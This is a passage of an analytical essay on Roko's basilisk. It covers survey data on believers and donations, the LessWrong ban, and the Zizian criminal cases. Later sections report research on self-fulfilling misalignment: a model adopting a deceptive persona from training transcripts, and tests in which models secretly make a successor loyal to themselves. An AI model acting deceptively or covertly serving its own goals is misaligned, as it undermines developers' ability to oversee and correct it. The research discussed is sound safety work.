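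*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*).

Bob's inaccuracy is 1/4 if he is 50% confident, and zero if he is completely certain either way. Being sure that he will fall is therefore as accurate as being sure that he won't. Bob has an excellent reason to prefer the second belief, but that reason is his desire to live rather than accuracy.

In another of her examples, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. All ten will come out if she is certain that there is no child in front of her, but each has only a 50% chance of coming out if she is certain that there is one. If she believes the child is there, she has to predict each of the other ten at 50%, for a total expected error of 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. If she denies it, she has an error of 1 for that child but predicts the other ten perfectly. So if she only wants to reduce her total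 error, she should deny that the child is there.

Almost nobody thinks this would be rational. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein still defend accuracy as the fundamental good for beliefs. They argue that beliefs are supposed to fit the world while acts are supposed to change it, so different rules apply to each. On this view, Emily shouldn't count the children she would bring out of the summerhouse in favour of her belief.

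In the basilisk case, if all 1,000 people shared the same confidence that the AI will exist, and that confidence governed whether they helped, they would be in Bob's position, and certainty either way could be accurate. But one person's belief makes almost no difference. If each of the others has a 60% chance of helping, the AI is practically certain to exist whatever that person believes, and if each has a 1% chance, it is practically certain not to. That person can therefore go by the evidence, as they would on any other question.

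### Whether anyone can believe at will

Even if disbelief would be useful, a person may not be able to choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Alston asked his readers whether they could start believing that the United States was still a British colony if someone offered them $500 million. He was sure that he couldn't, and doubted that anybody could.

Bernard Williams argued that the obstacle is more than psychological. To believe something is to take it to be true. If people could acquire beliefs at will, whether or not they were true, and knew they could, they could hold a belief while regarding it as false, which makes no sense. Jonathan Bennett replied with an imaginary people called the Credamites, who sometimes will themselves to believe something for which they have some evidence, and immediately forget how they came to believe it. Pamela Hieronymi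 argues that to believe something is to answer the question of whether it is true. Rewards and threats for believing have no bearing on that question.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued for religious toleration on the grounds that a magistrate can force people to obey but not to believe, so threatening them over their religion is pointless. By the same argument, it would be pointless for an AI to punish people for lacking faith in it. But the argument doesn't apply to the basilisk, which demands work and money, because threats can extract both.

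Other philosophers think people can choose some beliefs when the evidence is ambiguous. Carl Ginet describes a driver 50 miles from home who decides to believe she locked the front door. Blake Roeber imagines walking towards a blurred road sign. Far away, you should have no opinion about what it says, and close up, you should believe it says "Exit 15". He argues that somewhere in between, you may reasonably do either. The basilisk doesn't fit these examples very well, because a frightened reader is usually wondering whether its chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, rather than deciding between believing in it and having no opinion. Philosophers have studied control over degrees of confidence much less than control over belief.

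People can at least influence their beliefs slowly. Pascal advised unbelievers to attend mass and take holy water until faith came, although James thought that faith acquired by such a calculation would lack its "inner soul". Someone who loses sleep over the basilisk can stop reading about it late at night and talk to people who find it silly. Alston doubted that such methods are reliable, but they can be worth trying even if they don't produce a particular belief.

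Oya (2018), in *W. K. Clifford and William James on Doxastic Norms*, argues that if nobody can decide what to believe, there can be no moral or intellectual rules about how to form beliefs, and so both Clifford and James were mistaken. This may go too far, since people can still be responsible for what they read and how carefully they think about it. But it seems unfair to blame someone merely for being frightened, though they may be responsible for what they do about the fear.

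### Predicting other people and deciding for yourself

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, asks what a person who decides to quit smoking should believe about whether they will smoke again. The evidence suggests that quitting is difficult and that they may well fail. But someone who says they have quit and will probably smoke again soon doesn't seem to have decided to quit.

The same thing happens with the basilisk. Suppose that one in 20 frightened readers eventually sends money to the project. Then 5% is a good estimate of the chance that a frightened stranger will pay, and it would be wishful thinking to lower it because you would feel safer if nobody paid. You can still decide not to send money yourself. The statistic is useful as a warning, and a reader who knows that they panic at night might reasonably give a friend their bank card. But a person who estimates their own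 chance of paying as if they were forecasting the weather overlooks the fact that they can choose whether to pay.

A person who learns that 60% of the others are likely to help can't lower that figure to 40% by having more faith in them, and would be foolish to act as if they had. They can still refuse to help, and they can try to talk 200 of the others out of helping.

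## How many people believe the threat, and what their belief has done

To predict how other people will respond to the basilisk, we need to know how many of them believe in it. The best figures come from a 2016 survey of people who read LessWrong or had moved on to related blogs. Its organiser included several questions about the basilisk because he thought one or two would leave readers free to speculate about the answers.

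### What LessWrong's readers said in 2016

Of the roughly 2,080 people who answered the first question, 73% said they knew what the thought experiment was, 8% had only heard of it, and 19% didn't know it. The organiser then asked, "Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct?"

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
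| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

Someone might choose the middle answer because they find the logic valid but think no AI would bother to punish anyone. Such a person doesn't believe the threat, so the share of believers is probably much closer to 5% than to 28%.

Even 5% may be too high. Eight of the 75 people who accepted the basilisk argument had said that they didn't know what the basilisk was, and leaving them out reduces the share to about 4.6%. A few per cent of people will also say yes to almost anything in a poll, including that lizards run the world. The organiser regretted not asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, which would have shown how many of his respondents answered this way. He did include one check, a made-up story in a list of things people might have read. Seven people claimed to have read all of it, but only one of them was among the 75.

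The true share could also be higher, because some believers may have been too embarrassed to admit it. Eight people skipped the basilisk questions but continued the survey. Even if all eight were believers, they would hardly change the result, but other believers may have claimed they had never heard of the idea. The organiser doubted that there were many hidden believers, because he knew a lot of LessWrong users and expected most of them to be offended by the question.

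Of the 75 people who accepted the argument, only about half thought such thought experiments were dangerous for reasons related to decision theory. Among all respondents, 53% saw no danger of any kind. The most common worry, which 17% chose, was that the subject made everyone involved look foolish. Another 13% saw only a social danger, such as a cult using the idea.

About one person in five had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though more than half of these said it was only because they worried about everything. When asked separately for the longest time they had spent worrying about it, 53% gave some length of time. Apparently many people count a few seconds of unease as worrying but not as anxiety, so the figure depends heavily on the question's wording. Of the 804 people who had worried at all, 711 had never worried for longer than an hour. Twenty-five had worried for a week or more,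 including four who said it had gone on for years. People with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, were much more likely to have felt anxious about it.

These respondents were a self-selected group who liked reading about AI and decision theory and were willing to fill in a very long questionnaire. Their answers show that a few people accept the argument and that a few suffer because of it, but not how common either is among the general public or the engineers who build AI systems. It is also unclear which way the sample is biased. LessWrong's readers had more chances than most people to meet both the argument and the objections to it, and somebody who was terrified might have closed the page after seeing the word "basilisk" so many times. The answers also date from a time when few people had used a capable AI.

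### Whether belief moved any money

The basilisk becomes more likely only if believers act, and the survey also has some evidence on whether they do. Respondents who accepted the argument were about twice as likely as the others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. At first glance, this supports critics' long-held suspicion that MIRI profited from fear of the basilisk.

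The believers had given only $6,601 in total, about 5% of everything the respondents reported giving, which was roughly in proportion to their 5% share of the respondents. People who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely to donate, but the most common donation among them was $10. Roko's AI was supposed to punish people who gave less than all of their disposable income, so someone who really expected to be punished would probably have given more.

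The organiser suggested that people who are capable of worrying about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general, and donate for that reason. The survey can't test this, because anyone who fears the basilisk also fears AI. A single prankster could also have distorted the amounts, since an invented donation of $50,000 would have made up more than a quarter of the total. MIRI was trying to make AI safe, so a donation to it wouldn't obviously have made a punishing AI arrive sooner.

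In the coordination model, 1,000 helpers in a million were enough to give everyone else a reason to help. The share of the community that accepts the argument is much larger, at 5%, but these people only ticked a box in a survey, while helpers in the model give up a day of their lives to build the AI.

### Readers who can't stop worrying

The worry is serious for a small number of people. Roko wrote in 2010 that one person at MIRI, which then had a different name, had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. More than a decade later, the moderator who wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reported that a new user frightened of the basilisk or something like it still turned up on LessWrong about once a month. That figure includes only people who posted about their fear.

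The moderator doubts that better explanations would help these people much, since the worry tends to sustain itself. He or she asks them to consider why they are thinking about the subject. They may find it important or interesting, but they may also have already been anxious for an unrelated reason and attached that anxiety to the basilisk. Most of the advice is ordinary, such as getting enough sleep, taking a ten-minute walk, seeing friends and looking for a therapist. The post also includes a short script for people whose friends brush the subject aside, which they can use to ask a friend to take it seriously for a couple of conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. The moderator guesses that depression or anxiety in need of medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of the cases that last longer than a month.

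The moderator says these are guesses, having never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried. But the moderator knows roughly 100 people who take trade between distant agents seriously as a theory and still live quite calmly, so it is at least possible to think about the subject without panicking.

The post also argues that thinking about acausal threats is either dangerous, in which case you should stop, or not dangerous, in which case worrying is a waste of time. This overlooks the possibility that some practical step would help and that a person could find it by thinking. But someone who has already spent weeks repeating the same thoughts probably won't find that step by losing another night's sleep.

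### What the ban did

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He then banned the topic from LessWrong for about five years.

He later said on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he was shocked that somebody who believed he had discovered an idea that would make future AIs torture anyone who thought of it had promptly published it on the internet. He also said that, while shouting, he had failed to make clear that he thought Roko was wrong.

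Within months, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki was telling readers that LessWrong had censored an idea too horrible to know about, and that its members really believed this. RationalWiki's later article, *Roko's basilisk*, is more careful. It acknowledges that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk, but says some LessWrong users take it quite seriously. The survey supports both claims. But while the ban lasted, LessWrong's users couldn't explain on their own site what they thought, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The basilisk eventually reached academic journals. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a paper on religion and AI, treats the episode as an example of implicit religion.

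Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* attributes the argument's fame to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The 2016 survey fits this explanation. Only 20% of those who answered had first read the argument in Roko's post. Almost as many had found it on RationalWiki, and others had heard of it from friends, Reddit, the news or xkcd. This doesn't prove that the ban caused the spread, because a memorably named story about a vengeful machine god might have spread anyway. Still, the ban was a large part of what these outlets had to report.

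The ban could have backfired even if it made nobody more likely to believe the threat. Suppose that 1,000 people would have read the post if Yudkowsky had left it alone, and that 5% of them would have believed it, making 50 believers. If the ban brought in 100,000 readers, and only 1% of these more casual readers believed it, there would be 1,000 believers.

### The Zizians

Respondents who worried in 2016 that a cult might use the basilisk can now point to the Zizians, a small group around a blogger named Jack LaSota, who calls herself Ziz. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) describes the group as cultlike and linked to six deaths. According to Wikipedia, the basilisk heavily influenced the group's philosophy, and LaSota believes the basilisk is real. The Wikipedia article quotes her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe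 that if she kept trying to save the world, hostile AIs would torture her for it.

This threat differs somewhat from Roko's. His AI would punish people who did too little to bring about a good future, whereas LaSota's AIs would punish her for trying to bring one about. Giving in to them would mean doing nothing rather than sending anybody money.

The criminal cases are easier to follow side by side. The details come from HeadTopics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*.

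| Event | Deaths | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind, California, 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, whom Lind killed | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face charges of attempting to murder Lind and of murdering Borhanian |
| Shooting in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, faces murder charges |
| Killing of Lind, California, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
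| Shoot-out in Vermont, January 2025 | The border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, who had links to the group | Teresa Youngblut faces charges that include murdering Maland |

All of the defendants have pleaded not guilty, and Zajko has publicly denied killing her parents. Youngblut could face the death penalty, and WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that the judge suspended the deadlines for pretrial motions because the case was so complex. As of November 2026, the murder accusations were unproven.

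In her own federal case, LaSota has pleaded not guilty to possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive. Even *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a very hostile account by the conservative activist Ngo, states that prosecutors haven't charged her in connection with any of the killings. Her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that the group is a cult.

Even if all these charges are true, it doesn't follow that the basilisk was to blame. The dead include a landlord, a border agent and a member's parents, none of whom was building an AI or standing in the way of one. Lind died before he could testify about the earlier attack on him. If somebody killed him to stop him from testifying, no theory about superintelligence is needed to explain the killing.

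The group held many other unusual beliefs. Its members were committed to an extreme form of veganism, for example, and thought that the two halves of a person's brain could be separate individuals of different genders. It is therefore hard to justify blaming the basilisk in particular. The other members also may not have shared LaSota's beliefs.

People also notice this group because of the violence. The 2016 survey found 331 people who had felt some anxiety about the basilisk and 75 who accepted the argument, and a handful of defendants can't show how such people usually behave. A belief in hostile AIs may have made an isolated group more frightened and more reckless. A trial might produce letters or testimony connecting that belief to a particular act, which would be much better evidence than the fact that people who held the belief also had guns.

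### Stories that AIs learn from

Fear of AI could make AI more dangerous even if nobody gives in to a threat. People who are afraid of AI write about what it might do, and companies train language models on what people write. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, warned that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals itself. He wanted companies to test for this effect and, if it was real, to change how they trained their models.

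Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about commitment races, agreed with the essay but asked for a disclaimer. He feared that people would use the essay to tell pessimists to keep quiet, as though AIs would turn out well if everyone believed hard enough that they would. Turner at first thought a disclaimer would be too defensive, but then added a note saying that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make little difference to training data containing trillions of words and word fragments.

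There was already some evidence that models pick up habits from descriptions of models. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. In a more worrying case, Anthropic had published transcripts of a model behaving deceptively in an experiment. Its later model Claude 4 sometimes took on that AI's deceptive persona during training, probably because the transcripts had ended up in its training data. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

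Turner told Transformer that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that researchers were finding misbehaviour that looked suspiciously like what bloggers had predicted. The bloggers might have caused it, or they might simply have been right, or researchers might be finding only the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to look for.

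Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI from that text, along with unflattering stories about other intelligent non-humans. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, written by other AI systems in the style of news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on. AIs behaved badly in the third model's extra documents and well in the fourth's.

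Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The extra documents had described AIs in situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios. They had not covered situations like the other 1,503, so those scenarios tested whether a model had learned anything more general. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

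| What the model read | Scenarios like those in the extra documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI does affect a model's answers, but the evidence that stories about good AIs improve them is much stronger than the evidence that stories about bad AIs make them worse. Millions of stories about bad AIs raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% in familiar scenarios and not at all in unfamiliar ones, while stories about good AIs cut it to less than a quarter in both. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the rise to 51% doesn't show that the third model had learned to prefer it.

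The second model's result is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, because the model's rate fell in both kinds of scenario. But the filter removed both neutral and frightening discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

Before releasing a model, companies train it further to be helpful and safe, a stage known as post-training. After Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same post-training, the one trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away in a model that has seen a lot of it. But when they added the bad stories only near the end of the original training, some of the harm survived post-training. The benefit of the good stories also lasted. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest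 and harmless, the fourth model chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the first.

These models were small and far less capable than the best ones, and they answered multiple-choice questions rather than carrying out tasks. Training each one took about 20,000 hours on an expensive chip, and Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to train several copies of each, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary by chance. The models' post-training was also simpler than what leading companies do, and it aimed mainly to stop people from misusing a model rather than to stop the model from seizing power.

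That last limitation matters in a dispute with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario about a disastrous AI takeover drew complaints that it might help cause one. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group explains that it is not too concerned because it considers the original training on web text "a minority influence" on how a model finally behaves and thinks post-training matters much more. The gap between 9% and 34% counts against this to some extent, since both models had the same post-training. But a company that aimed its post-training at reducing deception and power-seeking might close most of the gap.

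A commenter on Turner's essay objected that even if nobody had ever written about deceptive AIs, a system that became much more capable than people would probably discover deception for itself, because deceiving people is often useful. If that is right, frightening stories affect today's models and perhaps the first few generations after them, but make little difference to the superintelligence they describe.

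None of this gives people much reason to stop writing about the dangers. In a LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the paper's authors said they didn't expect to recommend removing writing about AI from training data, because a model that knew nothing about how AIs go wrong would be worse at helping researchers and advising governments. Many of the helpful documents in the experiment described an AI that considers doing something bad and decides against it.

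Unlike the mugger's probabilities, these can be measured in a laboratory. A company can detect a change from 45% to 31% and respond by adding better stories to the training data. But the danger comes from text, whether or not anybody believes it, so a novelist who thinks killer robots are silly contributes as much to the training data as a blogger who fears them.

The experiments suggest that a future model trained on thousands of pages about the basilisk, an AI that punishes people for not having helped it, might imitate that AI. This would raise *f*, the chance that it punishes anyone, even if decision theory gave it no reason to punish. Tice and colleagues tested for behaviors such as deception, flattery and power-seeking, but didn't report testing for revenge. If their results apply here, the stories might affect little beyond a model's answers to questions about basilisks, and a company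 could train the habit away.

### Racing because others race

AI developers may also take risks because of what they expect of one another. A company that would prefer to spend a year testing a new system may release it at once if it thinks a rival is about to release one. The rival may be thinking the same. If both hurry, each will have been right about the other, though neither might have hurried if it had expected the other to wait.

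An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Two companies share a market worth 100. If they release their systems at the same time, each gets 50. If one skips testing and releases first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of an accident is zero if both companies test, 10% if one skips testing, and 12% if both do. An accident costs each company 500, whoever caused it. The table gives the average result for the first company.

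| | The rival tests | The rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | 50 | −30 |
| The company hurries | 30 | −10 |

Each company does best by doing what the other does, as in the stag hunt. Here, a company should test if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test, and otherwise hurry. So a rumour that made each company slightly more suspicious of the other could raise the chance of an accident from zero to 12% without any change in the technology.

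If an accident would cost each company only 200, hurrying is better whatever the rival does. It brings in 60 instead of 50 if the rival tests, and 26 instead of 0 if the rival hurries. The companies are then in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first case, a public appeal to slow down might be enough if each company believed the other would listen. In the second, somebody would have to make hurrying more expensive, for instance through heavy fines. An outsider can't easily tell which case applies, because it depends on how much of the damage each company expects to bear. Most of the damage might fall on other people, which makes the second case more likely.

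It is harder to show that belief drives the actual race. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a discussion on LessWrong, collects some possible cases. One contributor points out that Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that forces everybody to sacrifice what they care about, has influenced several of the leading AI companies, and wonders whether the essay helped bring about the kind of competition it described. This is weak evidence, because companies that compete for customers and investors have reason to hurry even if none of their managers has read an essay about racing.

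The same discussion quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He has a point about inevitability, since a developer who thinks disaster will come whatever anybody does has no reason to spend a year on testing. He also runs an AI company, and would benefit if fewer people thought such companies were about to end the world. But someone who believes that disaster is likely and *avoidable* has a strong reason to test and to press others to do the same, so that belief can reduce the danger.

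The race is worth worrying about even if the stakes are not astronomical. Several companies are already building powerful systems, and each can see what the others release. A person may reasonably think that the chance of a catastrophe is low, but instead of relying on a threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities, they would have to argue for this from evidence about the systems and the companies, as with any other industrial risk.

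The race strengthens the case for the basilisk mainly by raising *b*, the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence without any help from frightened donors. This means we can't assume that nobody will build the AI if nobody fears it. But the companies are racing because they fear one another, not because they want to appease a future machine. Their hurry is no reason to expect that whatever they build will try to find out who failed to donate.
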